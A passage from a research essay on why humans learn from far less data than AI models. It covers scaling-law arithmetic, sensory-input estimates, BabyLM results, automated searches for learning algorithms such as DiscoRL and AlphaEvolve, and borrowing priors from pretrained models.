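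Byrnes agrees that this comparison is unfair, but says a fair one would still favour people. He argues that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, companies would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what they have done. Knoche gives a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving, which is still far more than 30 hours.

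Patel makes a related point about language models, though not in direct reply to Knoche. He says that even after pre-training, hundreds of human experts have to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill. A model in training also makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. If evolution's work were the whole difference, pre-training should let a model catch up and then learn new skills as easily as an educated adult.

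This is a good objection to the claim that today's pre-training supplies everything a person brings to a new skill. It is weaker evidence that people have a better learning rule, because pre-training may miss the priors that matter. Patel's examples also show how much data companies use, which may be more than they need. Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on mathematical text. They averaged several models that each went through the text repeatedly, and got better results from 4 billion tokens than the usual method got from 73 billion. Language models can also pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in a prompt, as Knoche points out, although they don't retain it after the conversation ends.

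### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch the world. Knoche estimates that by the age of 12 a child's eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. He estimates that a very large training text of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, so by this measure the child has received about 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

Gwern objects that the number of raw bits matters little because most of what we see is repetitive. Someone sitting in a room looking at a screen receives an enormous number of bits and learns almost nothing from most of them. AI systems can represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than a language model is trained on.

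People who lack one or more senses offer better evidence. Byrnes thinks more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual, and that vision and hearing together make up more than 99.5 percent. Yet he says people who are deafblind or were born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. On his and Knoche's figures, a deafblind child would receive about 10<sup>13</sup> bits, less than a tenth of the information in the model's text. Byrnes gives these percentages from memory and cites no test results for deafblind people, but people would probably have noticed a large loss of general intelligence among the blind.

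Experiments with pictures and text have not supported the sensory explanation either. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes a track in which teams could add unlimited images to the usual amount of text. Three teams entered eight models, and none did better than the organisers' simple models. Current methods may be bad at combining images with text, since the organisers also cite evidence that sight helps children learn language faster. But blind children learn language largely without difficulty, so sight can't be the main reason people need so few words.

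### How much size can buy

Knoche's other explanation is that the brain is larger than any AI model. It has roughly 150 trillion synapses, and larger networks usually need less data to reach the same performance. A standard formula can be used to calculate how much less.

The formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, give it in essentially this form:

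L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The second term is the error due to limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The calculation has four steps:

1. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed amount of computation a developer who doubles N must halve D. The lowest error comes where a small shift from data to parameters no longer helps, which is where aA/N<sup>a</sup> = bB/D<sup>b</sup>.
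2. At that point the size term equals b/a times the data term, so the two together equal (1 + b/a) × B/D<sup>b</sup>.
3. With infinitely many parameters the size term vanishes. A smaller dataset D′ then gives the same total error if B/D′<sup>b</sup> = (1 + b/a) × B/D<sup>b</sup>.
4. Solving for the ratio gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)<sup>1/b</sup>.

The original fit has a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5. A later correction to the fit lowers this to about 7. Patel uses the same reasoning to argue that size cannot explain a gap of a factor of many thousands.

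The brain is not infinitely large. Knoche compares it with a frontier model rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain would be 15 times larger than that model. Under the formula, making a model 15 times larger cuts the data it needs by a factor of only about four.

But the calculation assumes that the developer starts with the best balance between size and data, and many don't. The Chinchilla researchers recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. According to Kim and colleagues, developers who want a small model that is cheap to run now use up to 2,000. Such a model is too small for its data, so it has more to gain from extra parameters. According to the same published fits, making it infinitely large would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 160 to 200.

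Size could explain much more of the gap between people and machines in driving than in language. Knoche notes that Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, while a human driver has thousands of times as many synapses.

The formula may also be wrong for a learner that repeats a small amount of data many times. It implies that extra data reduces error by the same amount in small and large models, but Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on up to 400 million tokens and found that larger models gained more from extra data. Kim and colleagues found that with much stronger penalties on large parameter values, the part of the error that depends on model size fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters, much faster than the Chinchilla formula implies. The benefit of size evidently depends on the training method.

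Gwern goes further and suggests that the brain may be an enormous network trained on little data with very large adjustments at each step. Such a network would perform badly for a long time, then settle on a solution that generalises much better than those of today's models. People would then follow a different scaling curve from today's models, and size would matter far more than the Chinchilla formula implies. Gwern thinks this is unlikely, but the idea shows that a better learning method and a bigger brain could together explain why people learn fast.

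### Whether learning from less data costs more computation

The last part of Knoche's explanation is model-based reinforcement learning, in which imagined practice replaces some real experience. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested such a system on 26 Atari video games, with about two hours of play for each. The system learns to predict the result of each action, searches through imagined futures before it moves, and uses its latest model to learn more from old experience.

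On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games, sometimes by a wide margin, but in Private Eye it scored about 100 points compared with almost 70,000 for the human. That game rarely gives rewards, so a player has to guess what is worth trying, and people's priors about objects are particularly useful for that.

Planning by simulating future moves takes extra computation, but better algorithms can reduce the amount. EfficientZero V2 scored higher than the original EfficientZero while simulating fewer moves. On simulated robots, it performed about as well as a rival system, TD-MPC2, but predicted 32 future states for each decision, compared with TD-MPC2's 9,216.

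Byrnes doubts that this kind of learning explains much about people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, trained on about 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest, he says, the 40 million would still matter. A person who replays a memory has to stop paying attention to the world, so mental practice mostly replaces experience instead of adding to it. He also rejects the idea that the brain unconsciously runs simulations much faster than real time. If he is right, EfficientZero V2 learns from little data in a different way than people do.

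Work on language models also suggests that extra training can partly make up for limited text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on an equal amount of new text. Xu and colleagues made the text harder to memorise by adding a second training exercise, in which the model predicts each next token with some of the earlier ones blanked out.

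| Method | Benefit | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four passes over the same text | Almost as good as new text | Up to four times that of one pass |
| Stronger penalties, larger networks and averaging (Kim and colleagues) | Worth about 5 times as much data | Many extra or larger training runs |
| Training on partly blanked-out text (Xu and colleagues) | Worth about 1.3 times as much data | A second pass through the network at each step |
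| EfficientZero V2 instead of EfficientZero (Wang and colleagues) | Median score of 1.29 instead of 1.09 | Fewer imagined moves |

Most of these gains required extra computation, but not all. BabyLM is a useful place to look for exceptions because its rules don't limit FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that scores were only partly linked to computation in the 2025 round, when some entries beat the best methods of earlier years. Byrnes's hope for an algorithm that saves both data and computation is therefore not unreasonable, but the savings so far have been modest.

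For language too, the known gains in data efficiency are too small to close the gap between models and children. Language models receive at least 100,000 times as many words as a child. Multiplying the benefits of infinite size, Kim and colleagues' methods and blanked-out text gives a factor of about 60 for a model that starts with the best balance of size and data, and about 1,300 for one trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter. Both figures count some benefits twice and extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Even the larger figure would leave a factor of about 100. Part of that is probably due to models learning things that no child knows, and the rest must come from priors or from a learning rule that nobody has found.

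The gap between language models and people isn't the same for every part of language. The best 2024 BabyLM entry came within 2.5 percentage points of people at choosing the grammatical sentence in a pair, but it scored only 58 percent on a test of everyday knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50. Learning grammar may therefore not require a special human learning rule. Children seem to have a greater advantage in understanding what the words are about, where priors about objects, causes and other people should help most.

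Building in priors by hand has not worked well in this contest. Hu and colleagues found that entries with built-in assumptions about language scored about 7 points lower than others. Entries with new training objectives scored 4 to 5 points higher, as did those with better-chosen text. If the brain has useful priors about language, researchers do not yet know how to write them down. The costly-prior account predicts this, but so does the view that no such priors exist.

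## Searching for learning algorithms with computers

If researchers can't write down the priors that help people learn, they could have a computer search for them. A program generates learning rules, tests each one in a training run, and builds on those that produce the best learners. DeepMind used this approach to find a reinforcement learning rule that beat every published hand-designed rule on Atari games.

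### How DeepMind's search worked

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses equations written by people to turn experience into changes in a network. In DiscoRL, the method of Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a second network called the meta-network does most of this work. The search is for the meta-network's weights, and it repeats four steps:

1. Many agents each play a game. An agent's network chooses the moves and also outputs several sets of numbers, some with no assigned meaning. The search can turn these into whatever predictions prove useful.
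2. The meta-network receives a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, its rewards and whether the game ended. It returns targets, which are the values the agent's network should have output.
3. The agent's network moves towards those targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first this teaches the agent nothing.
4. After a series of such updates, the program measures how well the agents play. It calculates how a small change in each of the meta-network's weights would have affected their reward, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

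When the search ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

Adjusting every weight at once in a direction that should help makes the search far more efficient than evolution's random trials, like having a display that shows which way to flip each of 100 switches.

The team ran the search twice. The table compares the two resulting rules. Its details come from a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). TPUs are Google's AI chips.

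| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Games used in the search | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen (randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (3D tasks) |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| Computation | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | Better than all published hand-designed rules | About the same |
| ProcGen | Better than published methods, though new to the rule | Better still, but part of the search |
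| Crafter, a survival game new to both | Competitive | Human level |

A core of this type performs at most about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, so the second search used no more than about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is well under 1 percent of GPT-4's training compute. The second search used nearly twice as much compute as the first, and its wider range of games improved the rule everywhere except on Atari. Two searches are too few to show how much a hundredfold increase in compute would help.

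DiscoRL has not brought machines closer to the sample efficiency of children. Its Atari agents trained for 200 million steps per game, hundreds of times more play than the two hours EfficientZero V2 had. The search rewarded agents for playing well, with no extra reward for learning from little data. A search for sample efficiency would have to score learners after only a little experience.

Two independent researchers have since tested the published rule. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined the memory that Disco103 keeps of an agent's training so far. In a simple catching game, agents learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo kept erasing the memory, they learned well only with multipliers from one to a thousand. Disco103 evidently uses the memory to cope with small rewards, a method that came from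 the search and not from a human designer. Disco103 also seemed to recover faster than DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, after Luo reversed the controls, but that lead disappeared when both algorithms stored the same amount of past experience.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) repeated the search with 16 games generated by random neural networks and about 1/150 of the steps Disco57 needed. The resulting rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games but lost to DQN on most of them. Disco103 itself lost to DQN on four of the six human-designed games. These agents had small networks and trained for only 4 million steps, conditions unlike those in which DeepMind developed the rule, but the result still shows that Disco103 is not better in every setting.

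### Earlier searches

The first searches mostly rediscovered known methods. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an evolutionary search that began with empty programs, changed them at random and kept the best. The search produced neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) rediscovered temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects each prediction using later ones. When they started instead from DQN, an existing algorithm, they found two new algorithms that also worked on tasks not used in the search.

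In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) used only toy environments to find a rule that was the forerunner of DiscoRL. The rule transferred to Atari games with some success. But as late as 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* said that searches with little built-in structure had not beaten hand-designed algorithms.

VeLO, also from 2022, used much more computation. It is a learned optimizer, a network that decides how to change another network's weights during training. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times the computation used for GPT-3, yet it failed on tasks with more than 600 million parameters. It did better on smaller models. *PyLO* (2025) found it competitive with Adam, the most common hand-designed optimizer, over long runs.

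Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues' own optimizer, took only 4.5 GPU-hours to train on images of 8 by 8 pixels, yet it beat both VeLO and a well-tuned version of Adam on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Human design made this possible. The team left the size of each step to the user, rescaled the optimizer's output and borrowed a technique from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that Muon still achieved a lower error than an improved Celo2 on a model of the same size.

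Celo2 needed hundreds of thousands of times fewer chip-hours than VeLO. The first successful search can therefore use far more computation than a later one needs, once people know which parts to leave out. The same may be true of evolution's search for the brain's priors.

### Searches that use language models

A random change to a program usually breaks it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose the changes instead. Automatic tests score each new program, and the best ones go into later prompts as examples. The models have learned from a lot of human code, so they can often make sensible changes to several parts of a program at once.

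AlphaEvolve's first contribution to AI training was faster code for multiplying large matrices, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These improvements save computation, but they don't reduce the amount of data a model needs.

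In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. They scored each algorithm by how much an opponent could gain by exploiting the strategy it learned, so lower scores were better. The best one, VAD-CFR, had the lowest score on 15 of 18 games, although the search had used only four.

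Three of its components accounted for most of its performance. The most important one left the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average that forms the final strategy. Without it, the algorithm was about 100 times more exploitable on new games. With only the three main components, the algorithm did worse on the four original games but slightly better on new ones. A search can therefore find short, general ideas, but it may mix them with details that help only on the tasks used in the search.

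In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The search improved performance in all 26 combinations of algorithm and task, with median gains of 32 to 84 percent depending on the algorithm. But when the search started from strong open-source code written by people, on nine of the tasks, the median gain was only 2.6 percent. On four of those nine, the program evolved from weaker code still scored below the open-source code. Much of the larger improvement probably came from catching up with good human practice.

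### Evolving networks that learn quickly

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint reviewed in eLife, tests whether an outer search can produce faster learners. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) evolved the starting weights of small networks. In each generation, every network trained briefly, and the three that performed best afterward became parents. Their offspring inherited the weights from before training, with small random changes, and so inherited nothing the parents had learned. This makes the method closer to biology than that of Shuvaev and colleagues.

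The task was to learn facts such as "a canary can fly." An ordinary network needed 1,597 passes through the data, while a network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Without this final training, the evolved networks were no better at the task than unevolved ones. Shuvaev and colleagues found the reverse with photographs, where networks had innate skill but did not learn faster.

With 100 networks per generation and 100 training passes per network, the search used 40 million passes to save each learner about 1,450. The total saving would match the passes used in the search only after about 28,000 networks had learned the task. A species with millions of members easily has that many learners, but a company that trains a few large models a year may not.

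One reviewer wanted a control that would show how much selection contributed, and thought the networks should have evolved on a range of tasks. The lack of varied tasks is a serious weakness, because the networks may have evolved a prior that helps only with the task they evolved on. A second reviewer called the method largely a rediscovery. Hinton and Nowlan had already combined evolution with learning in this way, and *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* and ES-MAML had done so with modern networks. This earlier work weakens the preprint's claim to novelty but makes the basic effect more credible.

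### Whether people will design the algorithm directly

Byrnes doubts that AGI will come from a search of this kind. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he points out that people directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. Engineers similarly designed aircraft by studying birds and aerodynamics, rather than by evolutionary search.

He also argues that automated search suits programs that need little computing power but are extremely complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but rest on a few simple principles that people can understand. He adds that an algorithm found by automated search would run much more slowly than one designed by people, because programmers could not understand it well enough to make it efficient.

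When Byrnes wrote this in 2021, he knew of no search for a complete learning algorithm that had matched the best human designs. Since then, Disco57 has beaten them on Atari, and VAD-CFR has beaten them on most of the games it was tested on. Byrnes could reply that people still designed most of the system in both cases. DeepMind's researchers chose the agents' networks, several of their outputs and the general form of the updates. The two cases show that search can improve a learning algorithm within a human design. They don't show that it can invent one as different from today's as Byrnes thinks AGI requires.

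His objection to incomprehensible algorithms has weakened. Searches with language models produce code that people can read and simplify, as Li, Schultz and colleagues did. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* also studied a learned rule and used the findings to write a short formula.

The computation needed to test learning algorithms is a stronger argument for human design, because people with a good theory need fewer trials. On Cotra's estimate, the largest training run of 2026 uses only about as much computation as 5,000 human lifetimes of learning, so a search for a human-level learning algorithm would have to rely mostly on smaller trials. Celo2 shows that a rule found in tiny trials can work on a model a million times larger, but VeLO shows that success on small models may not carry over to large ones.

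### Smooth progress or sudden jumps

DiscoRL improves its rule through many small adjustments. Searches that rewrite programs progress less predictably. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) notes that only 4 of 140 runs of FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, found its best-known mathematical result. More runs make success more predictable, and runs are taking less computation. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a top-ranked result from 2,100 calls to a language model, whereas FunSearch generated two million programs for one problem.

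Luck also affects the scores. One program from *RLDiscover* scored 3, 2,887 and 4 on the same robot task in three training runs that differed only in their random numbers. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods 40 times each on five problems. On one problem, the method that did worst with a single run did best with 40. The most dramatic jump, to more than four times any earlier score, came from a flaw in the scoring that gave a high score to a program that scheduled only one of the 100 required transactions.

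The largest gain in *RLDiscover* was 363-fold, but it was on a single task where the original algorithm had learned almost nothing. Other jumps have been small. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a way to multiply certain 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed. A discontinuity in AI would require a large gain across many tasks at once, and none of these searches has produced one.

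Outsiders might learn of such a gain late. When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, its data centres had been using one of the system's scheduling programs for over a year. DeepMind published Disco103 and its code, which allowed Luo and Gaspard to test the rule, but a company with a much better rule would have more reason to keep it secret. The rule might not stay secret for long, because other companies can run similar searches. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

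## Taking priors from models that are already trained

AlphaEvolve already uses what pretrained models have learned from human code, but a new learning algorithm might use much more of their knowledge. If pre-training has found some of the priors that help people learn, developers could give them to the new algorithm instead of searching for them again.

### Pre-training as a crude evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called pre-training "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Like Zador, he thinks evolution built a great deal into animals. AI developers can't repeat that process, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which also produces a starting point with a lot of knowledge and ability built in.

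Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through a small genome, while a pretrained model's weights are more like a finished brain. Developers can copy those weights exactly. He argued that evolution gives us an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pre-training gives a model the knowledge itself.

Priors are easy to borrow from a trained model because a new model can copy everything the old one learned, whereas a child inherits none of what its parents learned. But the copy also includes details that would not fit in a genome. Pre-training does force some compression. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 can store only about 0.07 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Even so, its weights take up roughly 2,000 times as much space as the functional human genome. If Zador is right that a tight limit on storage favours general rules,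 pre-training benefits from this effect much less than evolution did.

Karpathy replied that pre-training gives a network both facts and circuits for recognising patterns and learning from a prompt. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core", because he thinks the knowledge can get in the way. When he wrote his own code to keep eight GPUs in step, the coding models of 2025 kept trying to replace it with the standard component that most programmers use. Models now program much better, but an inherited expectation can still mislead a learner in an unusual situation.

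### Moving old weights into a new design

The attention layers of a Transformer compare each new token with every earlier one, which makes long texts expensive. Recurrent layers instead keep a summary of fixed size. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted Alibaba's Qwen3 models from Transformers to a mostly recurrent design in four steps:

1. Copy the weights of each attention layer into a new recurrent layer, wherever they fit.
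2. Train each recurrent layer separately to give the same output as the attention layer it came from.
3. Find the attention layers that matter most for recalling details, keep that quarter and replace the rest.
4. Train the whole network to match the original model's predictions, then train it further on longer texts.

The conversion took 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01 percent of Qwen3's pre-training data, and the new models performed about as well as the old ones. Earlier methods had needed between about 7 billion and 400 billion tokens. But Chen and colleagues note that converted models usually do worse than models trained from scratch in the new design. Reusing the old weights saves a lot of computation but may keep the new design from reaching its full potential.

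Brain-inspired models can also inherit weights. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes models that encode signals as brief pulses, as neurons do. The developers built them from existing models, using about 2 percent of the usual training data. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes using 14 billion tokens to convert a small Qwen3 model. The converted model scored 69.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.5 for the original, but it did slightly better on some tests of common sense.

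These conversions are only modest evidence that a brain-like learner could start from an LLM's weights. The pulses change how a network passes signals but not how it learns, and outside the attention layers, Chen and colleagues kept most of the old network. A learner built from very different circuits might have no parts that correspond to the old weights.

### Old models as teachers and components

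A teacher can help even when its weights don't fit the new design. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) also replaced three quarters of the attention layers in two models. They found that such models often fail at long chains of reasoning if they learn only from fixed texts. A small error changes the text the model reads next, which leads to more errors. The model hasn't been trained to recover from its own mistakes.

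Raje and colleagues therefore had the new model, or student, write its own text. At each token, training moved the student's probabilities for every possible next token towards those of the original model, or teacher. After 3 billion training tokens in all, the two students matched their teachers at finding facts in long texts and kept 83 and 93 percent of the teachers' scores in mathematical reasoning. The students averaged 67.6 and 72.2 percent on the reasoning tests, compared with 21.6 percent for the best earlier conversion. The aim was only to recover abilities that the conversion had damaged, so the experiment doesn't show that a student can go beyond its teacher.

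Developers can also transfer part of an old model. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) does this with diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in a flexible order instead of from left to right. Many of them start from an ordinary model's weights. The later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems, change those weights by a certain amount, and the method adds the same change to the diffusion model:

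new weights = diffusion weights + (ordinary weights after later training − ordinary weights before it)

This addition requires no further training, yet it improves the diffusion model almost as much as putting it through those later stages would. The method depends on the two models having a common origin, which a brain-like learner that starts from random weights would not have.

### Giving a network a chosen prior

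If researchers know which prior they want, they can train a network to have it. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, whose final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, chose the expectation that a language follows simple rules. They used artificial languages such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB, in which the only rule is to repeat AB. Their method has three steps:

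1. A program invents a language by combining basic rules at random, with simple combinations more likely than complicated ones.
2. A copy of the network learns the language from a set of examples and then takes a test on new ones.
3. The original network's starting weights change slightly, so that the next copy would learn that language better.

The network went through these steps 25,000 times. On new languages, it learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program with a similar prior. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program.

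The benefit nearly disappeared on real language. After learning from 8.5 million words that parents had said to children, the network with the chosen prior had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary one. Perplexity is roughly how many words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. The gap was larger, 51.2 against 57.4, for small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text.

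*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network acquired a prior. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after at most 15 passes through the examples of each language. With further training, the network overfitted. It also failed on a language in which each string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the Bayesian program could handle any number, but the network went wrong above 38. Training on 100,000 examples raised this limit only to 45.

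They conclude that the method provides a good starting point, but that nothing makes the network keep its initial assumptions once it begins to learn. A starting point counts as a prior in the broad sense, but it is a weak one if later training can overwrite it. Innate drives such as hunger and curiosity, by contrast, affect what an animal learns throughout its life. An old model that kept scoring a new learner's behaviour might have a similarly lasting influence.

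McCoy and Griffiths also tried ordinary pre-training in place of their own method, and it did not work well, which should worry anyone who hopes to borrow priors from LLMs. They argue that pre-training gives a network a head start on a task but only indirectly affects how it learns new things.

### Training on artificial processes

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for useful priors in data without any language. They generated sequences of 12-by-12 grids in which each cell has one of ten states. At each step, a small network with random weights sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Each sequence follows a different rule, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones.

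The models trained first on 164 million tokens of these grids, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They learned 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models that had not trained on the grids and finished with 4 to 6 percent lower perplexity. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which suggests the models had learned a general way of finding patterns.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* casts doubt on much of this gain. The team first reproduced a 5.4 percent improvement in a 400-million-parameter model. They then changed one setting, the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. With that change, the model trained without grids improved by 9 percent, and adding the grids no longer helped. Choosing one number well therefore helped more than 164 million tokens of artificial data, so a valuable prior can be very short and still easy to miss.

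The grids helped when the model had only 50 to 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child hears, and training on the grids was added to the computation used for text. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. When the total computation was fixed, training on the same text again worked better than using the grids. The models also forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once training on text began. Mixing some of that data into every batch prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve their predictions of text.

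Both the grids and McCoy and Griffiths's prior still help at the amounts of text children learn from. But they improve perplexity by about 10 percent or less, which is tiny compared with a data gap of five orders of magnitude. To explain or close much of that gap, borrowed priors would have to come from much richer sources than grids and artificial languages.

### Whether imitation would help a brain-like learner

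Ryan Greenblatt expects developers to combine early versions of a brain-like algorithm with LLMs. If they do, its benefits would at least partly merge into existing trends. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, he pointed out that almost any approach to AI can mix imitation with learning from reward. Brains imitate less than LLMs do, but he thinks a modified brain algorithm would probably perform better after 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of imitation training on the best data. That is about 5,000 times the computation Byrnes thinks AGI needs in total.

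Byrnes replied that imitation would hinder such a learner. An LLM trained on many examples of a remark in a certain context learns to produce it there. A person who hears a confusing remark asks what it means, and would probably understand less if something in her brain made her repeat it. He accepts that predicting what other people will say is useful, but he distinguishes this from imitating them. In a later discussion, Byrnes said that the brain has no "true" imitative learning.

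Even if mixing is possible, he also expects a combined system to be no better than an LLM. The jump he forecasts starts only when the new kind of AI does something impressive that LLMs can't do, so weaker combined systems before then would not count against his forecast.

Greenblatt answered that LLMs learn more from human data than how to repeat it. Training on miscellaneous computer code, for instance, makes them better at many other tasks. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether we call the process imitation or prediction, as long as human data lets AI pass through the human range of ability more gradually.

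Greenblatt has the better argument here. Byrnes accepts that prediction helps, so an LLM's knowledge could be part of the new system's model of the world, while learning from reward determines what the system does. The system would then not have to imitate anyone. Byrnes's stronger objection is that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like Transformer layers, so it may be hard to connect the two.

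They also disagree about what to learn from Go. Byrnes compares LLMs to older Go programs, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that, if the analogy holds, LLMs would automate a substantial part of human work before a new approach overtook the best people, and overtaking them would take a year or two and vast computing resources. That is very different from a small group doing it with a few chips. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, while AlphaGo Zero learned without them and became stronger. So imitation may produce a useful system sooner, but may not be necessary for the best one.

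### How an experiment could decide it

Nobody can settle the dispute yet, because Byrnes's algorithm has no working prototype. Once there is one, researchers could give four systems the same amount of additional computation:

- the prototype, starting from random weights;
- the prototype with an LLM as part of its model of the world;
- the prototype with the LLM and further training to imitate human text;
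- the LLM alone, with further training of the usual kind.

Each system would then learn skills that none of its training data covers, such as newly invented games and programming languages. The researchers would measure how much practice each system needed and how quickly it improved, since a high first score may reflect what the system already knew rather than fast learning. They would also have to repeat the test with weaker and stronger versions of the prototype, because Greenblatt's claim is mainly about early versions.

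Greenblatt should expect at least one combination to beat both the prototype and the LLM while the prototype is still weak. On Byrnes's view, the combination that imitates should learn new skills more slowly than the prototype alone and do no better than the LLM. If it did badly but another combination beat both, Byrnes would be right about imitation, though developers could still borrow from LLMs in other ways.

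Ineffable Intelligence's progress may provide earlier evidence. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners" with reinforcement learning. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, runs it. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is worth $5 billion and that its co-founders include Junhyuk Oh, first author on the DiscoRL study. If its systems overtook LLMs at general work without using any LLMs themselves, Greenblatt's argument would be weaker. But the company uses Google's data centres, so its success would not show that a gaming GPU is enough.

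### How borrowing could cause a jump

Borrowing priors makes progress more gradual if each new idea adds a little to models that are already improving. But it could make a sudden breakthrough more likely if those models contain valuable priors that nobody knows how to use. Developers have already paid for pre-training, so a single insight could make much of the priors' value available at once.

Suppose a pretrained model's priors could reduce the data needed for a new skill by a factor of 1,000, but today's methods achieve only a factor of 10. A single insight that made all the priors usable would bring a hundredfold improvement without any new search. If developers needed ten ideas instead, each might bring an improvement of about 1.6 times (1.6<sup>10</sup> ≈ 110), and progress would look much smoother. The size of the jump depends on how much of the priors' benefit is still unused and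 how many ideas it takes to use it.

Karpathy's work on OpenAI's Universe project is a small example of how pre-training can make an older idea useful. The agent he worked on operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it mostly pressed keys at random and so earned rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now train such agents on top of LLMs, and they are much more competent. A commenter in the later discussion with Byrnes makes a similar point about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which became central to the training of every leading model during 2025. A method that fits existing models can evidently spread fast, although it may first need years of development.

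Letting LLMs retain what they learn from a prompt could have a much larger effect. Karpathy suspects that the brain transfers some of the day's experience into its connections during sleep, and says LLMs have no equivalent. If someone found a good one, every strong model might soon become a better learner.

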